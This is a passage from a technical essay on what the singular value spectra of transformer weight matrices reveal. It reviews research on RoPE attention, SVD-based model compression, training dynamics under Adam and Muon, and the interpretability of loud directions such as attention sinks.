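xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K xⱼ

where R(Δ) contains the rotations. The tenfold edit above now changes the model, because the rotation mixes the two entries of a pair and the factors no longer cancel. Scaling both rows of a pair by the same factor still works, provided the keys undo it, and so does rotating the pair in both matrices. That leaves two free numbers per pair, as *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) shows, or 128 for a 128-entry head instead of 16,384.

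Grouped-query attention cuts the freedom further, since heads that share a key matrix must change together. By that paper's count, a layer with the shape of LLaMA-3-8B's has 1,024 free numbers in its queries and keys, compared with 524,288 for a layer of 32 separate heads without RoPE. Half of the 1,024 are rotations, which don't change singular values, but the other 512 are scalings, which can still change the singular values of the query and key matrices. RoPE doesn't act on the value and output matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that they keep their full freedom in ordinary multi-head attention with RoPE, so the case for analysing their product is at least as strong.

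With RoPE, the query-key product also depends on the distance between tokens. Suppose the query and key matrices both have rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the two entries form one rotating pair. At distance zero, the product has singular values 100 and 1, so one direction dominates. Once the pair has turned by 90 degrees, both singular values are 10 and neither direction does. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it passes 90 degrees within two tokens. In a 128-entry head with RoPE's original settings, the slowest pair takes about 13,600 tokens to turn that far.

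*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much this matters for each head. Its measure, ρ, is the energy of the difference between the product at distance Δ and the product at distance zero, divided by the energy at distance zero and averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the model's context length. When ρ is zero, the scores don't depend on distance at any of those values. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion weights, ρ was lowest in induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlation between ρ and a head's induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. A single spectrum at distance zero therefore summarizes many induction heads reasonably well, but a head with a high ρ needs a spectrum at several distances.

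Even the product can have a large singular value that barely affects the attention pattern. Attention converts a token's scores into shares that add up to one, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. If every earlier token has nearly the same component along some direction, a large singular value there raises all the scores together and leaves the attention pattern almost unchanged. Bento notes this problem and expects weight decay to discourage such components. Whether it affects a given direction depends on the vectors the head receives, so it can't be determined from the weights alone.

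### Output energy

The effect of the inputs follows directly from the singular value decomposition. For an input x, the output of a matrix W is

Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + …

Because the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, the squared length of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients. Averaging over inputs gives

mean of ‖Wx‖² = σ₁² m₁ + σ₂² m₂ + …

where mᵢ is the average of (vᵢᵀx)², the mean squared input along direction i. If the inputs average to zero, mᵢ is the variance along that direction, and one can read it off the activation covariance, the matrix that records how a layer's inputs vary. If they don't, mᵢ also includes the square of the average. A direction's contribution is therefore its energy multiplied by how strongly the inputs use it.

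Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and its inputs have variances 0.0001 and 1 along the matching directions.

| | Singular value | Share of energy in the weights | Input variance | Contribution to the mean squared output | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud direction | 10 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Quiet direction | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 99% |

The quiet direction contributes 100 times as much output as the loud one.

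Activations in language models are very uneven, so a ten-thousandfold difference in variance between directions is plausible. In Pythia-1.4B, an open research model whose residual stream has 2,048 entries, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds 93–94% of the activation variance at layers 3 and 12. That is roughly 30,000 times the average variance of the other 2,047 directions. At the last block, the top direction holds only 11%. Normalisation changes these ratios before the stream reaches a weight matrix, so they are only a rough guide to the matrix's input. They also don't show how well the singular directions of trained matrices line up with the activation covariance, which has to be measured separately.

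### Truncation by weight, by activation and by loss

Model compression tests at large scale whether singular values measure importance. An m by n matrix can be replaced with its top k directions, stored as two thin matrices that hold k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix, this saves space only if k is below half the width. Keeping 80% of the parameters means keeping 1,638 directions, or 40%, in a 4,096-wide square matrix, and 58% of the directions in a 4,096 by 11,008 feed-forward matrix. Plain truncation keeps the loudest directions, so it also tests whether a very large loud band is enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

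In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), Hsu, Hua and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to rate the similarity of two sentences, then sorted each layer's directions into ten groups by singular value. Deleting the group with the smallest singular values from every layer did about as much damage as deleting the group with the second-largest. This was an early result that suggested a direction's singular value can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. They then weighted the truncation by Fisher information, estimated from the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight (a rough proxy for loss curvature). To keep the calculation simple, they gave all the weights in a row the same importance.

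Plain truncation to a third of the directions cut BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 84.1 to 42.9, while the weighted version scored 59.4. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 80.1 and 82.2, so the choice of directions mattered much less after retraining.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, weight by activations instead. They run sample text through the model, collect a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and find a matrix S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ. For any replacement W′, the total output error ‖(W − W′)X‖ then equals ‖(W − W′)S‖. They can therefore get the best replacement of a given rank by truncating WS and multiplying the result by the inverse of S. Each singular value of WS equals the output error from deleting it. For the matrix in the table above, WS has singular values 0.1 and 1 (leaving out a constant factor for the number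 of inputs), so the order of the two directions reverses.

An earlier method, ASVD, scales each input entry by its average size and ignores correlations between entries. Wang and colleagues give an example in which, after that scaling, deleting a singular value of 0.1 causes a larger error (1.1) than deleting one of 0.9 (0.7).

Two later papers re-ran some of these methods on LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (Harder, Becking and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a new method that adds a measure of each weight's influence on the final output. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test platform. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with 80% of the parameters kept. The uncompressed model scores about 5.7.

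| Truncation weighted by | Wang and colleagues | Harder and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain) | 20,061 | 19,438 | – |
| Fisher information, by row | 1,727 | 22,026 | – |
| Size of each input entry (ASVD) | 11.14 | 116 | 8.60 |
| Full activation statistics (SVD-LLM) | 7.94 | 7.87 | 7.88 |
| Activations and influence (AIR) | – | 7.51 | – |

Plain truncation leaves the model little better than guessing evenly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 32,000. The loudest 40% of directions in the square matrices and 58% in the feed-forward matrices are not enough for ordinary text prediction. The activation-weighted model has the same number of parameters and works fairly well.

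The papers report widely different results for the methods in the middle rows. One likely reason for the ASVD differences is that standard ASVD searches for a separate rank for each matrix, while Harder and colleagues apply one rate throughout. The results for SVD-LLM agree to within 0.07, and the gap between SVD-LLM and plain truncation is too large for such differences to matter.

In this comparison, however, SVD-LLM uses new directions as well as a new order, because the singular directions of WS generally differ from those of W. Deleting W's original directions in order of σᵢ²mᵢ would test the output-energy formula more directly.

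Plain truncation also does much less harm in larger models. At the same compression rate, Wang and colleagues measured perplexities of 946 for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion one and 11.3 for the 65-billion one. SVD-LLM's perplexity on the 65-billion model was 6.58. Either singular values track importance better in large models, or large models have more directions they can do without. The figures come from a single model family and can't show which explanation is right.

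Which directions matter also depends partly on the text the model is given, as the formula implies. When Wang and colleagues took their sample text from C4, a large collection of web pages, instead of WikiText-2, perplexity on C4 improved from 15.84 to 13.77, while perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 7.94 to 8.62.

A large output still may not affect the final prediction, so Harder and colleagues also weight by loss. With 60% of LLaMA-7B's parameters kept, their method lowered perplexity from 13.81 to 11.27. They then replaced the influence scores with other numbers. Three different scores computed from the model's output all gave 11.27. Giving every weight the same score, which adds no information about importance, gave 13.80. Using each weight's own size was slightly worse, at 14.02. They think the older Fisher method fails because it averages importance over whole rows and ignores the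 activations.

Activation weighting has clear limits on newer models. For Llama-3.1-8B with 60% of its parameters kept, Shao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1,188 on C4 for SVD-LLM, compared with 9.10 for the full model. They also found that the ranking of the methods changes with the model and the compression rate. Published figures can also overstate performance. *Dobi-SVD* (2025), which truncates activations directly, reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B with 40% of the parameters removed, but Shao and colleagues measured 15.24 when they re-tested it. They leave out the storage tricks that some papers count towards their compression rates.

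Later methods refine what to preserve. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-LLM V2*, give each matrix its own compression rate, based on the error they expect truncation to cause there. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) introduces KFAC-SVD, which also takes the loss into account, and reports a WikiText-2 perplexity 49% below that of the best earlier method at a compression ratio of 0.7. *Complete-SVD* (2026) compares its method with KFAC-SVD and another recent method. Its perplexity on the sample text is within 1.3 points of the better of the two, but it beats both at following instructions in all three models tested. Two sets of retained directions can therefore predict text almost equally well but differ in how well they preserve another behaviour.

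Khilar (2026), in *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, compares error in the weights with error in the layers' outputs. In the attention-output matrices of Pythia-1.4B, a method that chooses directions jointly across layers reduced the error in the weights by 37% relative to a version of SVD-LLM. Yet it raised perplexity to 159, compared with 50 for SVD-LLM and 11.8 for the uncompressed model. Across nine configurations, the rank correlation with perplexity was 0.97 for output error and −0.43 for weight error. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, since the method with the largest weight error also had the worst perplexity, 758. Khilar tested one kind of matrix in one model and didn't include plain truncation.

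### High variance and prediction

Compression research tries to preserve a layer's output, most of which may lie along a few directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tests whether the directions with the most variance are the ones that matter later in the model. The experiments use principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks the directions of a set of activations by variance.

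Two of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream account for 90% of its variance after block 3. Salfati projected the stream onto its top directions in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The model needs information in the last 0.1% of the variance. But the experiment never removes the top directions, so it shows only that they are insufficient, and they may still be important. When one direction holds nearly all the variance, as in Pythia-1.4B, the directions that make up 95% of the variance can also capture very little of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

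In Mistral-7B, Salfati compared the top 128 PCA directions with the top 128 directions from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two sets of activations that correlate best with each other. The two sets were the outputs of block 15 and block 31, the last block. The PCA and CCA directions overlapped by only 4%, and Salfati describes high-variance directions as 96% uncorrelated with predictive ones.

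An overlap of four percent is close to chance. If overlap means the average squared cosine between the two subspaces, two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 3.1%. High-variance directions therefore seem about as related to the CCA directions as random ones are, and there is no sign that the two are kept apart. CCA also ignores variance, because it rescales all directions before comparing them.

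Salfati fits CCA on only 8,192 tokens, while the two blocks have 8,192 dimensions between them. With so few tokens, CCA can find near-perfect correlations even in pure noise, and directions fitted to noise would overlap with the PCA directions at the chance rate. Salfati adds a penalty that reduces this risk, and the CCA directions predicted the last block 23% better than the PCA directions did. However, "predictive" here means predicting a later activation, not the next token.

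Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, and finds that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to all 768 directions. Importance would then be roughly proportional to variance, which also conflicts with Salfati's conclusion that importance is spread broadly.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) provides some separate evidence for the general idea. It compares the main variance directions at the final layer with the direction that favours the predicted token, and finds angles of about 73 to 82 degrees between them. An angle of 90 degrees would mean they are unrelated.

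None of these experiments measures a weight matrix. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, while a singular value measures how much one matrix stretches a direction, so a direction can rank high by one measure and low by the other. Salfati's results are relevant to the weights only through the input term of the output-energy formula. They make it plausible that a loud direction could receive high-variance input, produce a large output and still have little effect on the prediction, but they don't identify any singular direction that does this.

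## How training makes some directions loud

The inputs to a layer determine how much output each singular direction contributes. They also shape the weights, because training computes every update to a weight matrix from the inputs that matrix received.

### Repeated updates and weight decay

Most weight matrices start as random numbers, with no outliers. Training then changes them in small steps that follow the gradient, a matrix of the same shape that records how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a single token, the gradient is

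G = δxᵀ

where x is the layer's input and δ records how the error depends on the layer's output. This matrix has only one singular direction, with x as its input direction and δ as its output direction. The gradient for a batch of text is the average over its tokens. Tokens that have similar inputs and need similar corrections add up along one direction, while unrelated tokens spread over many.

The same thing happens across training steps. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates to the 4,096-wide random matrix from earlier, whose noise edge is 2.56, and each update has one singular direction with a singular value of 0.001. If every update pushes the same direction the same way, that direction gains a strength of 10. It separates from the bulk after about 1,280 steps, when it passes the hidden-signal threshold. If each update has its own random direction instead, no direction gains as much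 as 0.01.

Strong directions can also speed up their own growth. When one layer feeds another, the gradient for a pattern in the first layer is proportional to the pattern's strength in the second, and vice versa. So for the same error, a pattern with strength 2 in both layers grows twice as fast as one with strength 1.

Weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same number, slightly below one, at each step, so on its own it leaves the energy shares unchanged. The shares change because the gradient renews only some directions. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, so decay removes 0.003% of every weight at each step. At a constant learning rate, a direction that receives no updates would lose half its size in about 23,000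 steps and 93% of it over their 90,000-step runs. Decay shrinks the random starting values in the same way, although noise in the updates partly refills the bulk. A direction that the gradient keeps pushing settles at the size where the push balances the decay.

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked how spectra change during training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank (an entropy-based measure of how many directions are active) fell in nearly every matrix. The top directions also settled earlier than the others. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank further, but too much shrank the whole matrix.

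A spectrum can become concentrated even without weight decay. In a small transformer trained on 30% of the possible modular addition examples, a few singular values came to dominate just as the model began to generalise, and neither happened without weight decay. With 90% of the examples, the model generalised and had low-rank weights even without it. Yunis and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on either true or random labels. It fitted both sets perfectly, but its middle layers had a much higher effective rank with random labels. This is consistent with the account above, since random labels leave fewer shared patterns for the updates to build on.

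The exact mechanism in large networks is less certain. The theory that strong directions grow faster usually assumes that the output directions of one layer line up with the input directions of the next. Yunis and colleagues found no such alignment at the start of training and only weak alignment later, although very strong weight decay increased it in the transformer.

They also deleted either the top or the bottom half of the directions from every matrix except the last. Keeping the top half gave results close to the full model's. This is weaker evidence for the loud band than it may seem, because the top half holds about 89% of the energy even in a square matrix of pure noise.

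### Frequent patterns and heavy tails

Many spectra have a long tail, possibly because language has patterns of every frequency. If a few patterns were common and the rest negligible, training would leave a few isolated spikes instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, study the effect of frequency with a simple model of memory, in which each fact pairs an input vector with an output vector and the weight matrix stores the sum of these pairs. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, the singular values of the first gradient are nearly proportional to how often each fact appears. Facts with relative frequencies of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would therefore produce singular values that follow a power law with no gap.

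The match with frequency weakens as training continues, because a fact the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient. The final spectrum therefore only partly reflects how often each fact appeared. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the best- and worst-learned facts first widened and then closed.

In *Spectra*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of frequency in real language models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, about 1.5% of the gradient's directions formed a spike, with singular values 10 to 100 times those of the tail. Dividing each token's loss by the token's frequency lowered the largest singular value by more than 25%, and shuffling the words within sentences raised the leading values by up to 75%. They conclude that the spike mostly reflects common grammar, while the tail holds meanings specific to a context.

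The evidence for that division is limited. Huang and colleagues measure absolute changes, and the tail values are so small that a 25% drop across the whole spectrum would look much like a drop in the spike alone. The shuffling result also shows that a gradient spike can grow because the model is making large errors, so a loud gradient direction may not be something the model has already learned.

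Garbers and Oh found the same general pattern in eleven GPT-2-style checkpoints that differed in size, language and training text. In the attention-output and down-projection matrices, total energy rose with depth and the spectrum became more concentrated in the last few layers.

They then gave new models similar spectra before training, but with random directions. After 90,000 steps, the version that copied the typical sizes and concentration had a validation perplexity of 21.93, compared with 21.68 for an ordinary random start. This suggests that the shape alone helps little. But the test may not be sensitive enough, because a model that started from most of the weights of a trained Chinese GPT-2 also ended at 21.68. If real learned directions gave no advantage by that point, the lack of one here is only weak evidence that the spectrum's shape doesn't help.

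### Spikes outside the task

Training can also create loud directions that the task doesn't need. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows this in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights after each small sample of data. The inputs are random vectors with 1,000 entries, and the correct answer depends on only one direction in the input space. The first layer's weights can therefore be split into a part that responds to that direction and a part that responds to everything else.

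Training gives the second part structure, even though its inputs are random and have no connection to the answer. Each update is the outer product of the sample and an output vector with one number per neuron. That number depends on the prediction error, the neuron's outgoing weight and the slope of its activation function. Part of this output pattern recurs from sample to sample, because the error depends on the relevant input and the outgoing weights change gradually. The updates therefore accumulate along a few output directions.

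Over five runs, the largest energy in the irrelevant part averaged 63.3, while the noise edge at the start was 4. The total energy of that part had grown by only about 15%, so growth of the bulk can't explain this spike. The spike was small compared with all the irrelevant weights, but its share per neuron was 40% of the average energy of the useful part. Its size relative to the network stayed about the same when Demir and Doğan changed the network's size, so it is not an artefact of small networks.

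The spike adds variance to the network's predictions, which their analysis shows can only increase test error. In a separate simulation, they held the irrelevant directions at their starting values, and test error fell. That change also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing overall, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the spike alone.

An outlier can therefore be a real product of training, well above the noise edge, and still carry no information about the task. But Demir and Doğan note that the spikes created by one very large gradient step usually lie in directions relevant to the task and help learning. Their own result is for a shallow network trained on one sample at a time, with each sample used only once. At the same step size, the large batches used for language models would average out much of the random input that the mechanism depends on. Language also has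 no known list of irrelevant directions, and a direction that is useless for one task may be useful for another.

### Muon and Adam

Training algorithms differ in how strongly they respond to loud gradient directions, so comparing them is a good test of what loudness means. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each entry by its typical size. (AdamW is the version with a separate weight decay step.) This evens out individual weights but not necessarily singular directions. Muon also keeps a running average, called the momentum, but equalises its singular values:

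M = UΣVᵀ becomes UVᵀ

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes this as removing the singular values and keeping only the directions. If the momentum were the small matrix from earlier, with singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, Muon would replace it with the matrix whose rows are about (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Both singular values would then be 1, so the first direction's share of the energy would fall from 90% to 50%.

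Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes each singular value toward 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) explains that the accuracy of the result depends on the initial size of the singular values.

Equalising the update helps most when the layer's inputs are concentrated in a few directions, because an ordinary gradient step has to be small enough to be safe along the loudest input direction, which slows learning along all the others. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) predict that an equalised step will reduce the error more than an ordinary one when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the stable rank of the inputs. The nuclear rank is the square of the sum of the gradient's singular values divided by the sum of their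 squares. For the small matrix, it is 80/50, or 1.6. In small language models, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that inputs to feed-forward matrices had low stable ranks throughout training, while the gradients often had large nuclear ranks.

This affects large models in current use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. Much of the published evidence on loud bands comes from LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with Adam.

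Muon leaves flatter spectra in the weights than Adam does. Wang and colleagues trained language models with 160 million weights and compared four measures of spectral concentration, averaged over ten random starts. In the value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices, Muon's spectra were flatter from early in training. They also varied little between runs, while Adam's depended heavily on the random start. Muon's spectra were also flatter in the query and key matrices.

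They then used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The table shows perplexities calculated from their validation losses after 10,000 steps, for models without a gate projection.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 50.6 |
| Query and key | 49.0 |
| Value and attention-output | 43.1 |
| Value, attention-output and feed-forward | 36.1 |
| All | 35.4 |

Almost all of the gain came from the value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices, which researchers often describe as the model's memory. The flatter query and key spectra made little difference, so a flatter spectrum is not valuable in itself.

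Muon's benefit for memory was greatest for rare facts. Wang and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam both learned the common facts almost perfectly, but Muon did much better on the rare ones. In their theory, if a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one, so its first gradient is about 16 times as strong. A plain gradient descent step large enough to learn the common facts leaves the rare ones close to chance, while Muon's equalised step learns both almost equally well. Adam can behave either way, depending on how the facts are represented.

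These Muon models were also better, so they don't show that equally good models can have different spectra. For a closer comparison, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with each algorithm, and tuned them to similar scores on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks. The Muon model had higher stable rank and spectral entropy in its query, key and value matrices throughout training. They also point to similar measurements in larger models.

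In a small example from their theory, a layer with two inputs and one output must turn the input (3, 1) into 1, starting from zero weights. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, converges to the weights (0.25, 0.25). Simplified Muon converges to (0.3, 0.1). Both give the right answer, but their singular values and input directions differ, so the data alone don't determine the spectrum.

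### Suppressing the loudest updates

Muon raises weak directions and lowers strong ones. *Spectra*, by Huang and colleagues, introduces an algorithm of the same name that changes only the strong ones. It finds the top 1.5% of directions in the momentum, reduces their singular values to the typical level of the rest, and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged.

Dominant spikes may suppress learning in the tail. Adam divides its updates by the square root of the second moment, a running average of squared gradient entries. A spike that makes these entries large also shrinks the tail's updates to the same weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, the spike directions accounted for about 97% of the second moment's energy, compared with about 50% of the averaged gradient's. When Huang and colleagues removed the spike from the second moment, the tail updates became about 100 times as large.

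Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect. The second moment contains only positive numbers, and a matrix of positive numbers of similar size always has one dominant direction. With a common decay factor of 0.95 for the running average, even gradients of pure noise would produce a second moment with about 95% of its energy in that direction. Removing it also removes the average level of the second moment, so the tail updates grow enormously whether or not the gradient had a spike. A fairer comparison would remove the spike from the gradient before squaring. If the spike held half of the gradient's energy, spread evenly over the entries, the tail updates would grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

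Huang and colleagues give a second reason, which doesn't depend on these figures. If most of the batch-to-batch variation in gradients lies along the spike, that variation limits the learning rate for the whole matrix. Training is then slow along directions in the tail, even though they could tolerate larger steps.

They also argue that Muon equalises too much, because the weakest directions are mostly noise and equalising them amplifies it. Their measurements support the claim about noise, since the weaker a direction was, the more it varied between batches relative to its strength. They also found that the weakest directions barely matched before and after the Newton-Schulz iteration. This doesn't show that the iteration did any harm, because it makes the singular values nearly equal, and directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable anyway.

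The training results are stronger evidence. On a LLaMA3-8B model trained on 50 billion tokens, the new algorithm reached the same loss 30% faster than AdamW and improved average benchmark accuracy by 1.62%. It also had a lower final loss than Muon. A model can therefore learn at least as well when the loudest part of each update is much weaker. But this result only concerns spikes in updates. A direction that receives small, consistent updates can still become loud in the final weights.

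### What flatter spectra imply

If two models are about equally capable but one has a flatter spectrum, that level of capability doesn't require the other's extra concentration. Some of the loudness in the more concentrated model must come from its training recipe. By this argument, the loud band's share of energy doesn't measure how much of the model's ability is there, and comparing energy shares between models trained in different ways could be quite misleading.

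The comparison by Qu and colleagues is the best support for this, but they matched the models on a combined benchmark score, which can hide differences in particular behaviours. They also measured query, key and value matrices separately, and shifting scale between paired matrices can change such spectra without changing the function. This strengthens the case that a single matrix's spectrum depends on the recipe, but it doesn't show how much the two models' functional products differ.

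Flattening a spectrum doesn't necessarily change the order of its singular values. Values of 10 and 1 are much more concentrated than values of 3 and 2, but in both pairs the first direction ranks above the second. The most useful directions could still have the largest singular values in a Muon-trained matrix, though by a smaller margin.

Muon's update rule gives this reply some support. With weight decay λ, a direction that every update pushes the same way approaches a singular value of 1/λ, regardless of how large its gradients were. If the updates keep changing sign, the singular value stays much smaller. Loudness under Muon therefore depends more on how consistently training pushes a direction than on how hard. Consistency may be a better sign of use than gradient size, but the spikes Demir and Doğan found suggest that something can recur in training without helping the task.

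Deleting directions from both Muon-trained and Adam-trained models would test the reply. If loudness ranks directions by use, deleting the top directions of a Muon-trained model should have more effect than an equally large edit elsewhere, even though those directions hold less of the energy than they do under Adam. If the ranking is mostly a product of Adam, that difference should shrink or disappear in the Muon-trained model. The comparisons of Muon and Adam above measure spectra and performance separately, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

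### Leading directions of change in small models

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) examines what the dominant directions do while transformers with about 290,000 weights learn arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Xu takes 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights, writes each as a list of 131,072 numbers, and finds the directions that account for most of the change. These are directions of change over a short stretch of training, not singular directions of the final weights. Each can alter every attention matrix in both layers at once.

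The pattern of leading directions changed when the models grokked. In all 12 runs that grokked, the gap between the second and third leading values shrank by a factor of 15 to 110. A comparable drop occurred in only one of the 24 control runs, which either lacked weight decay or used formulas the model failed to generalise. The gap separates the two groups well, but it is an absolute difference, so it would also shrink if the updates became smaller once the model had learned the task.

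Xu tested what a leading direction does by moving the weights slightly along it and recording how much the residual stream changed for each pair of input numbers. For addition, the size of the change rose and fell as a single wave over the possible sums. Multiplication also gave a single wave, once Xu reordered the numbers to match its structure. The pattern for subtraction combined several waves, and no simple set of waves described the pattern for x² + y². For addition and multiplication at least, the leading directions were closely related to the arithmetic the model was learning.

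This structure would be easy to miss when inspecting the model's parts, because the leading directions were spread almost evenly across the attention heads, and a small move along one of them changed about 40 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions. The structure was visible only in which inputs the move affected.

Xu also tracked the singular values of the query and key matrices themselves. Shortly before the models generalised, the two largest values were nearly equal, and then the first became much larger than the second. A loud direction emerged in the weights at about the time the models learned the task. But the tests with waves were on the directions of change, so they don't establish what that loud direction in the weights does.

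## What loud directions encode

A singular value measures only how strongly a direction acts. To find out what the direction does, researchers look at either the words nearest to it or the text that activates it.

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the first approach multiplies the output direction u by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those whose logits the direction would raise most if no later layer changed its output. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the same step on the input direction v lists the tokens whose vectors lie nearest to it. Reversing the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so every direction has two lists, one for each sign. The second approach runs text through the model and records which tokens' activations have the largest component along v. It needs data, but it doesn't assume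 that later layers leave the output unchanged.

### Word clusters in GPT-2

In 2022, two researchers at Conjecture applied the vocabulary method to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks. The value-output products of its attention heads gave coherent clusters of words. In one head in block 22, separate directions listed words about writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another head in that block had fire and ice as opposites. Feed-forward matrices also gave clusters, and theirs extended to smaller singular values. Query-key products gave nothing readable, perhaps because attention often depends on syntax and position more than on meaning. Random matrices gave no clusters, so the clusters come from training.

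The researchers examined the matrices that feed the hidden layers and labelled the top 40 directions in each block by hand, 960 in all. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its listed tokens shared a theme. The interpretable share rose with depth, and in the first few blocks most directions made no sense. The share followed an inverted U by rank, with the top direction usually unreadable, the middle ones clearest, and a smaller share interpretable further down.

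They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for each list and used a separate prompt to check the proposal. Across the top 30 directions in three sizes of GPT-2, it judged about 70–80% interpretable, and this share changed little with rank. The researchers call the absence of the inverted U a major inconsistency. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, so the flat curve may partly reflect false positives. Neither test included lists from random matrices, which would have shown how often each judge finds a theme in noise.

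Readers of the work raised two objections that bear on loud directions. The first was that directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable, so their word lists could be accidents. The researchers replied that the values in their example were reasonably spaced, falling roughly exponentially. But an exponential decline over 64 directions leaves only a few percent between neighbours, so some of them could still be unstable. The second objection was that latent semantic analysis, an old technique that decomposes a table of how often each word occurs in each document, also produces readable themes. Coherent clusters can therefore come from simple word statistics, so they don't prove that a layer is processing meaning.

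The Conjecture researchers also deleted single directions. In a prompt that called for "fire", removing the fire direction lowered that word's probability more than removing other directions from the same head did, while removing the ice direction raised the probability of "fire". So the labels had some predictive value, although a single edit was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

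### Why the top direction is often generic

In these GPT-2 matrices, the top direction almost always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Davis Brown reported a similar pattern in image classifiers, based on work with colleagues. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the ones below it. It tended to respond to a texture, like fur or hair, that many classes share.

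A loud direction that encodes word frequency fits the way training builds such directions from recurring patterns, since a language model has to favour common tokens over rare ones in almost every sentence. A pattern that nearly all inputs share does little to distinguish them. But it may be wrong to call the direction uninterpretable just because a list of common tokens has no theme, since the model has learned word frequency and uses it all the time.

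Loud directions can also encode position. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined the query-key product of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small and found that its top direction responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones. They also found first-token directions at the top of several other heads, across different tasks.

These directions are probably part of a wider pattern called the attention sink, in which one uninformative token, usually the first, receives much of the attention. A head's attention shares must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so a default target is useful.

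### From a feed-forward layer to an attention sink

Sinks usually coincide with a few very large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of these among the about 40,000 activations in a LLaMA-2-7B hidden state. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. They always occur in entries 1,415 and 2,533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Entry 2,533 also corresponds to the query-matrix column that Dewage and colleagues found to be unusually large in all 32 layers. That column may therefore be part of the mechanism that produces sinks, although neither paper tests this.

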